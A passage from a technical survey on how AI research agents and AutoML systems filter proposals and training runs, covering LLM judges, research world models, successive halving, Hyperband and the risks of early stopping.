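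The compute limit takes very little work to apply as a filter, so the ordering rule would put it near the front. But it removes every good idea that exceeds the limit, and no later filter can recover them. The limit applies while the system is still looking for directions, so many of these ideas may never become proposals, and a count of rejected proposals would miss them. Volunteer reviewers often criticised the papers for narrow experiments, though we can't tell from their reviews whether the compute limit was the cause.

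### What the counts can't show

DeepScientist tested about 1,100 of its 5,000 ideas (22%), and 21 of those tests (1.9%) led to an advance. Its filter keeps only the top-scoring new idea in each cycle, so it can pass over a good idea because another in the same cycle scored slightly higher.

Filtering also cost more than in the example above. Each idea cost about $5 in model calls and each test about $20, which comes to $25,000 for ideas and $22,000 for tests. It is less clear how much GPU time the filter saved. Weng and colleagues put an average test at about one GPU-hour, so testing the other 3,900 ideas would have taken about 3,900 GPU-hours and $78,000 in model calls. But their total of 20,000 GPU-hours works out to about 18 per test, and their estimate of more than 100,000 GPU-hours for testing everything fits that higher figure. If one GPU-hour per test is right, the filter mainly saved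 model fees.

The counts show how often the selected ideas succeeded, but they don't give the filter's retention rate. If the 3,900 untested ideas contained G that would have succeeded, the retention rate is

21 / (21 + G)

If none of the ideas the filter rejected would have succeeded, the filter kept 100% of the successful ideas. If 39 of them would have succeeded, which the random tests can't rule out, it kept only 35%. The counts of ideas, tests and advances would be the same in both cases.

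*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* reports a much higher success rate. Its system tries to improve on a published method, and the researchers generated about ten ideas to get one that worked. They rejected some of the others after reading them, and the rest failed to beat the published method.

That success rate of one in ten isn't comparable with DeepScientist's. The ideas were filtered before they were counted, because the prompt for generating them excludes proposals that need large computational resources or extensive data collection, and discourages too much focus on innovation. The system can also try up to 50 times to improve each idea's code, and it stops when a result beats the baseline, so some of its successes may be luck. The researchers acknowledge this, and they found that some apparent gains came from invalid code. They attribute their lower cost partly to a more modest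 goal of finding only one working idea per paper.

### Improving proposals before judging them

A filter evaluates a proposal as written, but an agent can rewrite a vague proposal into a better one. The order of filtering and revision also matters, because an idea that fails as a rough draft might pass after revision. Revision uses tokens, so the agent has to choose which drafts to revise.

Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, compared ways of making this choice. For each of ten topics, a language model wrote 16 rough ideas. One method revised every idea in the final selection, while others revised only four ideas per topic. The most successful method picked the four one at a time, each time taking the idea with the highest value of

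0.65·q − 0.35·d

where q is higher for better-ranked ideas and d is the idea's similarity to the closest one already picked. The same model then judged the results. An idea counted as strong if it scored at least 6 and wasn't a near-duplicate of another.

| Ideas revised | Strong ideas per run | Tokens per strong idea | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first ideas kept | 0 | – | 2% |
| None, best-ranked ideas kept | 0 | – | 7% |
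| All | 21.8 | 5,387 | 24% |
| Four at random per topic | 22.2 | 4,859 | 19% |
| Four weak but fixable per topic | 22.4 | 5,181 | 19% |
| Four varied per topic | 23.7 | 4,492 | 17% |

In this experiment, revision made by far the largest difference. Filtering the unrevised drafts by rank would have been worse than not filtering them, because the best-ranked ideas scored lower on average than the first ones the model wrote (2.7 against 3.9).

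The evidence covers only how good the proposals looked, because nobody ran the experiments. A small model both wrote and judged the proposals. Four judge models from other families also scored the revised ideas higher, with an average of 6.9 out of 9 against 5.3. But they scored ideas from the method that revised everything slightly above those from the varied selection, so the advantage of variety is fewer duplicates for less money, rather than better individual ideas.

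Choosing four ideas at random produced 94% as many strong ideas as choosing for variety and used almost the same total resources. Random choice also gives a badly written draft of an unusual idea the same chance of revision as any other draft.

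## What language-model judges discard before any experiment

Unlike a syntax check, which rejects a program for an error anyone can verify, a language model that rejects a proposal as unpromising is making a prediction. The agent then skips the experiment, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. A few studies have also tested the rejected proposals, so they can measure how many good ones a judge would discard.

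### How a language model ranks proposals

*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of screening programs written for scientific tasks. In each, a language model reads the task description and the code before anyone runs the program. Four of the methods need only a prompt. The last column follows from the study's settings.

| Method | What the model does | Programs read to rank 100 |
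|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | Gives each program a score from 0 to 100 | 100 |
| Tournament | Picks the better of two programs, over six rounds of pairings | 600 |
| Worst of a group | Names the three worst of ten, over ten random groupings | 1,000 |
| Ranked lists | Sorts a few programs at a time while moving along the list, from three random starting orders | Depends on how many it sorts at once |

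Absolute scoring uses the fewest tokens, but the judge has to apply the same scale to every program. Comparing programs avoids that problem but uses more tokens. In another method, the judge sees four similar programs and their results before giving a score.

The researchers also used programs with known results to train two scorers, both based on the small language model Qwen3.5-9B. Each scorer reads a program once and outputs a number.

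### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are excellent. A filter that rejects every proposal classifies 95% of them correctly but keeps none of the excellent ones. Another filter keeps 500 proposals, including 41 of the excellent ones. It classifies only 53% correctly (the 41 excellent proposals it keeps and the 491 others it rejects), but its retention rate is 82% and it halves the number of proposals to test.

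A correlation between predicted and actual results has a similar weakness, because it mostly reflects how well the filter orders the ordinary proposals. One of the two trained scorers has this problem, since it learns to predict the rank of every program. The other learns only to put the top 5% above the rest. For each pair of a top program i and an ordinary program j, with scores s_i and s_j, its training penalty is

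log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The penalty is 0.05 if the top program scores 3 points higher than the other program, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. Training never compares two ordinary programs, so ordering them correctly does not reduce the penalty.

The discard ratio, d, is the fraction of proposals that the filter rejects, starting from the bottom of its ranking. If β(d) is the fraction of top proposals lost at that ratio, the most that a filter can safely discard is

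d*(ε) = the largest d for which β(d) ≤ ε

where ε is the loss that the user will accept. Random rejection loses top proposals at the same rate as all others, so a user who accepts a loss of 18% can discard only 18% of proposals at random. A filter is useful if it can discard more than that for the same loss.

If scores and true quality both follow bell curves, even a weak scorer, with a correlation of 0.4 between the two, can discard half of the proposals fairly safely.

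| Share of proposals kept | Top 5% kept by the scorer | Top 5% kept at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 50% |
| 20% | 49% | 20% |
| 5% | 19% | 5% |

An excellent proposal usually belongs far above the middle of the ranking, so the scorer has to be badly wrong to put it in the bottom half. Much smaller errors can push it out of the top 5%.

Xu and colleagues offer a proof that discarding weak proposals is easier than finding the best one, but it assumes that the two proposals on either side of the cut differ more in quality than the best and second best do. This may often be false, because a large pool usually has many proposals of similar quality near the middle.

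### Blind variation and selective retention

The study's title refers to a theory of human creativity in which people generate ideas without knowing which will work, then use experience to choose among them. Xu and colleagues applied both steps to 12 tasks in biology, spaceflight, machine learning and neuroscience. Five language models wrote the proposals.

For the first half, blind variation, the researchers gave the models descriptions of each task with varying amounts of detail. Each model wrote 112 proposals per task at each level of detail. It then saw the full description when it turned an idea into code, so the missing details affected only the choice of idea. The researchers scored each proposal as

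creativity = originality × utility × non-obviousness

Originality is 1 − log g / log n, where n is the number of proposals and g is the number that express the same idea. With 112 proposals, a unique idea scores 1 and an idea that appears ten times scores 0.51. Utility is the program's improvement over a baseline, as a fraction of the best improvement found. Non-obviousness is a language model's estimate of how hard it would have been to foresee that the idea would work. The model's estimates correlated at 0.56 with those of five researchers.

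With the same prompt, less detail raised the creativity of the top 1% of proposals from 0.462 to 0.530 and average non-obviousness from 0.609 to 0.713. The utility of the top 1% also rose, from 0.524 to 0.571, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so this difference could be chance. The evidence that less detail makes ideas more unusual is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the best ones more useful.

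For the second part, selective retention, the scorer trained to recognise top programs ranked 5,783 test proposals. When it discarded the lower-ranked half, it kept 82% of the top 5% by utility and 79% of the top 5% by creativity. Each top 5% is about 289 proposals, so the filter lost about 52 of the most useful and 61 of the most creative, whereas a random cut would have lost about 145 of each.

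The filter kept almost as many of the most creative proposals as of the most useful ones, even though training on past results could have led it to reject unusual ideas. But the two groups probably overlap, because the creativity score includes utility.

The prompted judges kept clearly fewer of the top proposals. Showing them four similar programs with known results made no significant difference. The scorer trained to predict every program's rank beat many of the prompted judges but not the scorer trained on the top 5%. Each prompted judge ranked programs that the same model had written, so a misunderstanding that led to a bad program could also have led the judge to approve it.

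The filter was trained on the results of 40,733 other proposals for the same 12 tasks, about 3,400 per task, all of which the researchers had already run. Since the filter halves the number of tests, it has to screen about 6,800 proposals for a task before it has saved as many tests as its training used. Running thousands of tests per task is feasible when each takes minutes, as these did, but not when each takes a week. The filter might still be worth having if the training results come from earlier searches that someone needed anyway.

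The researchers then added both halves to SimpleTES, an existing search system. Final scores rose on all five tasks they tried, for instance from 0.906 to 0.918 in gene expression analysis and from 0.629 to 0.679 in anomaly detection. The new version also needed fewer tests to match the original's final score. Each search generates 1,600 proposals, so the filter's training data amounts to about two full searches per task. The study doesn't show whether the filter works on a task it wasn't trained on.

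### Lenient and strict judges

Most research agents have no such training data and rely on a prompt. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompted judges can recognise a plan whose experiments could properly test its hypothesis. They started from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and kept those whose reviewers agreed closely about soundness. A language model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, but not its results, producing 641 sound proposals and 458 weak ones.

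Twelve language models judged every proposal twice, once with a standard prompt to give a structured assessment and once with a strict prompt to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong. The first two rows below are averages across the models, and the last two are derived from them.

| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Weak proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
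| All proposals approved | 84% | 29% |
| Sound proposals among those approved | 63% | 72% |

Before any filtering, 58% of the proposals were sound. The standard prompt rejects so few proposals that the share of sound ones barely rises, which mainly wastes money on weak experiments. The strict prompt rejects more good ideas. Judges using it approved 29% of all proposals but kept only 36% of the sound ones, compared with the 29% that a random choice of the same size would have kept.

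The same strict prompt also affected models very differently. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 approved 66% of the sound ones and 28% of the weak ones. Anyone who wants a stricter judge should therefore first test the prompt on proposals of known quality.

The conference reviewers had seen each paper's results, which could have influenced their view of its soundness, so 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models with the standard prompt still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers considered weak and 91% of those they considered sound. The models can detect obvious problems. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their experiments with ones that didn't match the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

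### A preference for polish and for safe experiments

A judge can also respond to how a proposal is written. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from conference papers and used a language model to write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims. Others removed substance or introduced a logical flaw. Six judges scored them all.

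On average, four general-purpose judges scored the version with more substance higher 50% of the time, and preferred a plain, strong version to a polished, weak one 55% of the time. Ties count as failures, so these figures aren't directly comparable with guessing. Individual judges varied widely. Without background literature, one scored the version with more substance higher 86% of the time and another did so 2% of the time.

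Style had less effect on which ideas ranked highest. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in a new style, 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30 (about five ideas) changed. This may partly reflect altered content, since human checkers found that about 7% of a sample of rewrites changed the substance. The effect on a real ranking could still be larger, because real proposals vary in style and a boastful one may compete with a plain one. Asking the judge to think about style helped little, but a trained add-on that identified the style for the judge raised the earlier figures of 50% and 55% to 76% and 90%.

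In rTaste, Kanke examined how well research agents rank their own proposals. Each of six models, working alone or as a team, read a recent paper and proposed five small experiments. The model set a passing threshold for each experiment, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked the five. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and three models assessed the results.

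In 38% of cases, the agent's top choice was the experiment that the assessors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the agent had written down first worked about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

Experiments ranked first passed their thresholds 47% of the time, and those ranked last passed 29% of the time. An agent that ranks this way favours experiments that are likely to pass, even though half of the sound experiments that didn't pass still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. Passing also depends on the threshold. In four cases, agents proposed essentially the same test and got results that supported the hypothesis. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

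Kanke also asked the six models to rank one another's experiments. The experiments they ranked first were less likely than random picks to be non-obvious ones that went beyond the paper. Such experiments were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest, which is evidence that the models are biased against a worthwhile class of ideas. The agents' own first choices were non-obvious about as often as random picks, so they didn't show this bias. Other language models judged which experiments were valuable or obvious, and they too tended to rank obvious experiments higher. If anything, that would make the non-obvious ones look less valuable than they were.

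### Ideas that lose their appeal when tested

Some of these errors may come from the difficulty of the task, since human experts also struggle to judge an idea on paper. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. All 43 ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and weren't allowed to change the core method. Experts who didn't know where the ideas came from scored them from 1 to 10, both before and after the researchers carried them out.

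| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures that the reviewers used both times. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores than the human ones, but that difference isn't statistically significant. The study assigned ideas at random instead of choosing the highest-rated ones, so the winner's curse doesn't explain the drop.

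Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw the results, they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Six of the AI ideas had called for human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic ones, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out.

Scores given to AI-generated ideas before any experiment were a poor predictor of which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09, although 24 ideas are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.3. If the true correlation is zero, a filter based on such scores would discard the best ideas as often as random rejection would.

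Zhang describes a follow-up in which Si and others automated the experiments. A search guided by the experimental results beat its baselines, but models trained with those results as a reward could lose variety in their ideas. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-written economics papers were 2.23 standard deviations worse than human ones in idea quality and 0.90 worse in execution, so weak ideas seem to be the bigger problem in that field.

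*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) cites HindSight, a study in which ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later research. Those ratings may have been wrong, but good ideas can also go unpursued. Kanke cites two other 2026 studies in which automated judges reproduced experts' preferences only partly or little better than chance.

### Evidence that screening helps

Judges do much better when they predict the effect of a specific change to a known system. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gain from changes it hadn't seen, sometimes after showing it records of earlier experiments. They call a model that makes such predictions a research world model.

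The judge then picked 3 of every 16 candidates. The researchers had run all 16, so they could calculate the regret, which is the best gain in the group minus the best gain among the 3 picks.

| Setting | Random picks | Judge without records | Judge with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (bits per byte) | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 |
| Diffusion language model (bits per byte) | 0.0109 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 |
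| Training for mathematics (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Training for coding (percentage points) | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Speed of a running model (tokens per second) | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

Even without records, the judge's regret was between 16% and 79% lower than that of random picks. Records reduced the remaining regret by an average of 58%. The judge saw between 34 and 536 records, far fewer than the 40,733 results used to train the selective retention filter but far more than the four examples that failed to help the prompted judges in that study. Having more than four examples may be one reason the judge benefited when those judges didn't.

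Records from other training setups also helped. Using 244 records from four other setups, and none from the setup being tested, cut average regret by 52% across five setups, although regret rose slightly in one of them. This matters for new projects, which have no results of their own to learn from.

A simpler method, which averages the most similar past results, can predict wrongly, though. One candidate was a variant of the Muon optimiser. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so the averaging method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But the system already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. The language model, without any records of past results, predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

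The advantage continued over repeated rounds. In five simulated searches, the judge chose 24 experiments from 128 candidates over eight rounds. Starting with records from the same system raised the final best gain by 15.8%, and starting with records from other systems raised it by 11.6%.

The experiments behind the records took 171,862 GPU-hours, or about 65 each. Coding experiments averaged about 407, so the 34 coding records would have taken roughly 14,000 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues point out that better predictions don't guarantee more effective research once the resources used to collect data are included. They also mention AI research preference models, a related approach that compares candidate plans and code.

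The candidates were concrete changes with a measurable effect on an existing system, which are probably easier to judge than open-ended research ideas. Low regret also doesn't imply a high retention rate. A judge that misses the best candidate but picks one almost as good has low regret, even if it misses the same kind of candidate every time.

### Measured and inferred losses

The loss from a judge's filtering can be measured only by running the proposals it would reject. Both the trained filter's loss of 18 to 21% of top proposals and the regret of research world models were measured this way. Two such filters with independent errors would keep about 67% of the most useful proposals, but this figure is calculated rather than measured.

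SoundnessBench measured how often strict judges reject plans that reviewers considered sound. It didn't run the plans, so the number of successful experiments lost can only be inferred. The same limit applies to successful experiments lost among the ideas that dropped out of the top 30 when their style changed. rTaste ran every experiment, but the agents knew that their rankings wouldn't affect which ones ran, so we can only infer that a judge in control of a real budget would discard non-obvious experiments.

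A judge may score proposals the same way at any budget, but the budget limits how many it can approve for testing. For the scorer with a correlation of 0.4, testing 5% of proposals instead of half would raise the share of top proposals lost from 19% to 81%. A bias that does little harm under a large budget could therefore exclude most of a class of good ideas under a small one.

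## Stopping weak candidates early in AutoML

After choosing its candidates, an agent can still save compute by stopping some of them before their training ends. AutoML systems have done this for more than a decade, but research agents mostly train every run to its end, as Zhao, Li and colleagues point out in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026). Early stopping is another filter, and it can reject a candidate that would have won because it predicts the rest of a run from the first part.

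### Successive halving

Suppose an AutoML system has 27 candidate configurations of a model and can train each one for up to 27 epochs (passes through the training data). Successive halving trains all of them briefly, keeps the best, trains those for longer, and repeats. Despite the name, many versions keep a third of the candidates each time.

| Round | Candidates | Each reaches | Epochs if runs restart each round | Epochs if runs resume |
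|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 epoch | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 epochs | 27 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 epochs | 27 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 epochs | 27 | 18 |
| **Total** | | | **108** | **81** |

Training every candidate to the end would take 729 epochs, so the method saves at least 85% of the compute.

Suppose that one of the 27 candidates would be the best after 27 epochs but ranks twelfth after one. Only nine candidates go on, so the system drops it. No later round can bring it back, and the log contains only its mediocre score after one epoch.

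A longer first round would help, but the same budget would then cover fewer candidates. According to *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016), one can tell two candidates with final losses ν₁ < ν₂ apart for certain once each is within (ν₂ − ν₁)/2 of its final loss. Candidates that improve slowly or end close together therefore need longer runs.

Their analysis also shows why halving is so attractive. Let α be larger when losses settle more slowly, and β larger when good candidates are rarer. To get within Δ of the best possible loss, the required budget grows roughly as

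- Δ^−(α+β) if every candidate gets the same amount of training
- Δ^−max(α,β) with successive halving, ignoring logarithmic factors

With α = β = 2 and Δ = 0.1, that is 10,000 units compared with 100. But α describes the slowest candidates, because the proof uses the largest gap between any candidate's current and final loss. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a slow starter will survive if the first round is only long enough for typical candidates.

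### Hyperband's longer brackets

The right length for the first round is usually unknown in advance, so Hyperband runs successive halving several times, with a different first-round length each time. Li and colleagues call each run a bracket. With a maximum of 27 epochs and a factor of 3, there are four brackets.

| First round | Later rounds | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 27 candidates for 1 epoch | 9 reach 3, 3 reach 9, 1 reaches 27 | 108 |
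| 12 candidates for 3 epochs | 4 reach 9, 1 reaches 27 | 99 |
| 6 candidates for 9 epochs | 2 reach 27 | 108 |
| 4 candidates for 27 epochs | None | 108 |

Hyperband draws new candidates at random for each bracket. Other slow starters may therefore begin in a bracket with a longer first round, but the twelfth-placed candidate doesn't get a second chance.

Suppose one in 27 random candidates would beat all the ordinary ones by epoch 27. A comparison eliminates such a candidate if it happens before the candidate's advantage appears, and keeps it otherwise. The table shows the chance of finding at least one such candidate with a total budget of about 430 epochs.

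| When the advantage appears | Successive halving, four times | Hyperband, once | 16 random candidates, all trained fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 98% | 84% | 45% |
| Epoch 3 | 0% | 56% | 45% |
| Epoch 9 | 0% | 31% | 45% |
| Epoch 27 | 0% | 14% | 45% |

Successive halving misses the slowest candidates entirely, while Hyperband puts them at a sixfold disadvantage. Random search treats slow and fast candidates alike, but it does much worse than the other two methods on fast ones.

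### What the guarantee covers

In the worst case, short runs don't predict final results, and only the candidates that start on full-length runs get a fair test. Hyperband is then slower than random search by a factor of at most s_max + 1, the number of brackets (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018, *BOHB*). In the example, this factor is four, because Hyperband fully trains four random candidates while random search trains 16.

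This guarantee compares Hyperband with a random search that has the same maximum run length. Both would miss a candidate that needs 40 epochs, just as autoresearch, with its five-minute cap, would miss a change that takes longer to show a benefit. Li and colleagues also describe a version that keeps raising the maximum. They tried it in only one image-classification test, where it did worse than the fixed version within the budget they allowed.

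When short runs are informative, Hyperband's cautious brackets use extra compute to protect slow starters from being dropped too early. On three image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search, but repeating only the most aggressive bracket did better still on two of them. Someone tuning the method on such results would drop the longer brackets and lose that protection.

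BOHB combines Hyperband with Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to choose promising candidates. It keeps Hyperband's brackets but fills them mostly with candidates similar to earlier successes. It bases its predictions on the longest run length with enough results, so misleading short runs lose influence as longer ones accumulate. Until then, BOHB may propose fewer candidates that improve slowly, because they scored badly in short runs. To limit this risk, it draws a fraction ρ of candidates at random, which makes the worst-case slowdown (s_max + 1)/ρ. If a third of candidates are random, the worst-case slowdown in the example rises from a factor of 4 to 12.

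### Why early rankings go wrong

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as it trains, and two curves can cross even when both are smooth. Suppose that after t epochs one candidate has an error of 10% + 20%/t and another has an error of 5% + 40%/t. After one epoch, their errors are 30% and 45%. The errors are equal at epoch 4, and by epoch 27 the second candidate's error is 6.5%, compared with 10.7% for the first.

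In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested how crossing learning curves affect successive halving. They used 24 standard learning algorithms and varied the amount of training data rather than the number of epochs. Successive halving almost always chose the best or second best of five algorithms whose curves rarely cross, but did so less often with five whose curves cross frequently. About 14% of all curves had irregular shapes, such as an error that rose with more data. The share was 28% for simple neural networks and 3% for random forests, so the risk of stopping a good candidate early depends on which algorithms a search compares.

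Some useful settings make a model improve more slowly at first. Strong regularisation, which stops a model from memorising its training data, often has this effect and helps only once a model with a weaker setting starts to overfit. A low learning rate changes the model less at each step, so the model can be behind early even if it ends at a better solution.

The learning-rate schedule causes a subtler problem. Many training runs use cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate η from a peak to near zero over a planned length T:

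η_t = ½·η_max·(1 + cos(πt/T))

After one epoch of a 27-epoch schedule, the learning rate is still 99.7% of its peak, whereas a run planned for one epoch would have finished its decay. These two kinds of run can rank candidates differently. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains that a training method that tolerates high learning rates can lead for most of a run before another method, which benefits more from the final decay, overtakes it. If successive halving resumes its runs, it compares candidates before that decay. If it restarts each round with a complete short schedule, it compares finished models, but the best settings for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

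Not every schedule choice causes such reversals. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) examined warmup, the gradual rise in learning rate at the start of training. For a model with 100 million parameters, the final learning-rate decay mostly preserved the ranking of warmup lengths. Where the ranking did change, longer warmups, which make slower progress at first, moved up after decay.

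### Short-horizon bias

Wu and colleagues (2018) named this kind of error in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They studied systems that adjust a model's learning rate according to how much the loss improves over the next few steps. Their main example is a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, with random errors in each step.

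Two directions are enough to see the effect. If x_i is the distance from the minimum in direction i, h_i is the steepness, s_i is the noise and α is the learning rate, each step changes the expected squared distance to

(1 − αh_i)²·E[x_i²] + α²s_i²

The first term is progress towards the minimum, and the second is the bouncing that noise causes. The loss is half the sum of h_i·E[x_i²]. Here, the steep direction has h = 1 and s = 1, and the shallow direction has h = 0.01 and no noise. The model has been training at a learning rate of 0.5, so it is bouncing around the minimum in the steep direction (E[x²] = 1/3) but is still far from the minimum in the shallow direction (E[x²] = 100). The loss starts at 0.667.

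| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.470 | 0.234 |
| Cut to 0.05 at once | 0.563 | 0.489 | 0.422 |
| Cut to 0.05 at step 160 | 0.619 | 0.470 | 0.112 |

Cutting the learning rate immediately removes most of the bouncing, so it does better in a ten-step comparison. But the model then hardly moves along the shallow direction, and by step 200 its loss is almost four times that of a run that cuts the rate later. A system that judges each choice over ten steps would therefore cut the learning rate too early.

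Wu and colleagues show that the bias arises only when training is noisy and some directions are steeper than others. If either condition is missing, the short-sighted schedule is also the best in the long run. Most neural network training meets both conditions. In their tests on real networks, automatic tuning lowered the learning rate too fast and the final models were poor.

### Scores that need no training

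Neural architecture search, a branch of AutoML that looks for good network designs, sometimes evaluates designs without training them. It passes a small batch of data through each untrained network and calculates a score from the network's response. These scores, called zero-cost proxies, take so little compute that a search can rank thousands of designs.

They can also favour a visible trait of the design over its quality. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022), a collection of such scores for many designs and tasks, made it possible to measure these biases, including preferences for large networks. The preference often goes unnoticed because larger networks also tend to do better. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.7 with final accuracy, network size has the same correlation with accuracy, and the score and size have a correlation of 0.9. Among networks of equal size, the score's correlation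 with accuracy is then only about 0.22:

(0.7 − 0.9 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.22

Such a score would reject many small, efficient designs before they were tested, so a larger budget for each test wouldn't help them. Newer scores use other signals. The one in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns* (2026), for example, is based on which parts of the network each sample activates. Comparing a new score with a plain parameter count is a simple way to check whether the new score adds anything.

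### How often early rankings hold

In ordinary tuning, early rankings are often good enough to decide which candidates to drop. *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2023) found that judging every candidate after one epoch worked surprisingly well on common benchmarks because good and bad models separated early, and it called for harder benchmarks for that reason. A follow-up, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024), found that discarding models after one epoch often did not significantly reduce final performance.

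Some of the best recent evidence on language models comes from Zhao and colleagues, who collected 225 pretraining and fine-tuning runs in 24 groups. Runs within a group differed in settings such as learning rate or model size. For each group, they examined the effect of keeping only the run that was leading at an early point. The loss below is the gap between that run's final result and the best final result in the group, as a share of the group's range from best to worst.

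| Training completed when choosing | Average loss from keeping only the leader |
|---|---|
| 6% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 2.8% |

The early leader finished first in 51 of the 72 cases (24 groups at three points). In the other 29%, choosing it gave up about 17% of the range on average. Stopping in stages did better. When Zhao and colleagues kept half the runs at 20% of training, a quarter at 35% and one at 50%, the average shortfall in each collection was at most 0.0068 nats of training loss. For comparison, changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of 0.006 nats in a separate experiment of theirs.

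Results were less consistent for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Keeping only the leader at 20% of the way through training lost 0.2% of the range in one collection of runs and 30% in another, which had only three groups. The public logs may make early rankings look more reliable than they are, because the study used runs that finished and would miss slow starters that people had already stopped.

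Larger models may be harder to judge early. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tuned direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. They compared the ranking of configurations about 30% of the way through training with the final ranking.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
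|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the final order | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.90 means that about 86% of pairs of configurations are already in their final order, and 0.63 means about 72%. At 4 billion parameters, the configuration that ranked first early also ranked first at the end, so the imperfect ranking did not change which one was best. Each configuration ran with only one seed, so part of the disagreement between early and final rankings may be noise.

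Mahadik and colleagues also simulated several search methods on their results, using four ways to estimate the scores of untested settings. BOHB clearly beat random search under three of them, and ASHA, a version of successive halving for parallel machines, did so under two. Only CQR, which uses past results to choose candidates but trains each one to the end, clearly beat random search under all four.

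The ranking of the best candidates can also change even when the overall correlation is high. *Super Apriel* (2026) compared many arrangements of layers that trade quality against speed within one language model. The overall ranking was stable during training, but in the 15-billion-parameter version, the ranking of the best arrangements at each speed fluctuated strongly. An arrangement chosen early could therefore differ from one chosen at the end.

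Predicting the rest of each candidate's learning curve can work better than ranking candidates by their current scores. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) tested this approach on models trained on data that changes over time. It reduced the loss among the top three choices to about the variation between random seeds, using less than 16% of the training data. Stopping candidates gradually took less data than making one early cut.

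### Changes that act late

Most of this evidence comes from searches over settings that affect a run from its first step. A research agent can also propose a change that takes effect only later in the run, and the early part of the learning curve contains no information about such a change.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by training 72 small language models for 500 steps each. In half of them, they froze the embeddings (the numbers that represent each word fragment) from step 150, which raised the final loss by an average of 0.116 nats. In pairs that differed only in this change, the model ahead at step 100 finished ahead 46% of the time, which is close to chance. The figure was 45% for pairs that differed only in the length of the final learning-rate decay.

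Keeping only the leading run in each group of 12 worsened the result by 0.060 nats on average, while keeping the top three worsened it by 0.004. Keeping three used 40% of the compute needed to train all 12 runs, compared with about 27% for keeping one.

A description of the change was even more informative than the curves. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 what the code would do, both picked the better run in all 36 pairs that differed in freezing. The models could have done this by assuming that any change does harm, so a second experiment included late changes that helped. The models got 36 and 35 of 36 pairs right. However, these changes were of a familiar kind and had large effects. On the 225 public runs, letting the models replace the leader cut the average loss from 5.0% of the range to 3.3% and 2.7%, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

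A research agent usually knows when its change should take effect, because it wrote the code. It could use that knowledge to decide when to make the first comparison. If a change starts at step 150, any decision to stop the run at step 100 must be based on something unrelated to the hypothesis.

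## Replacing an expensive experiment with a cheap one

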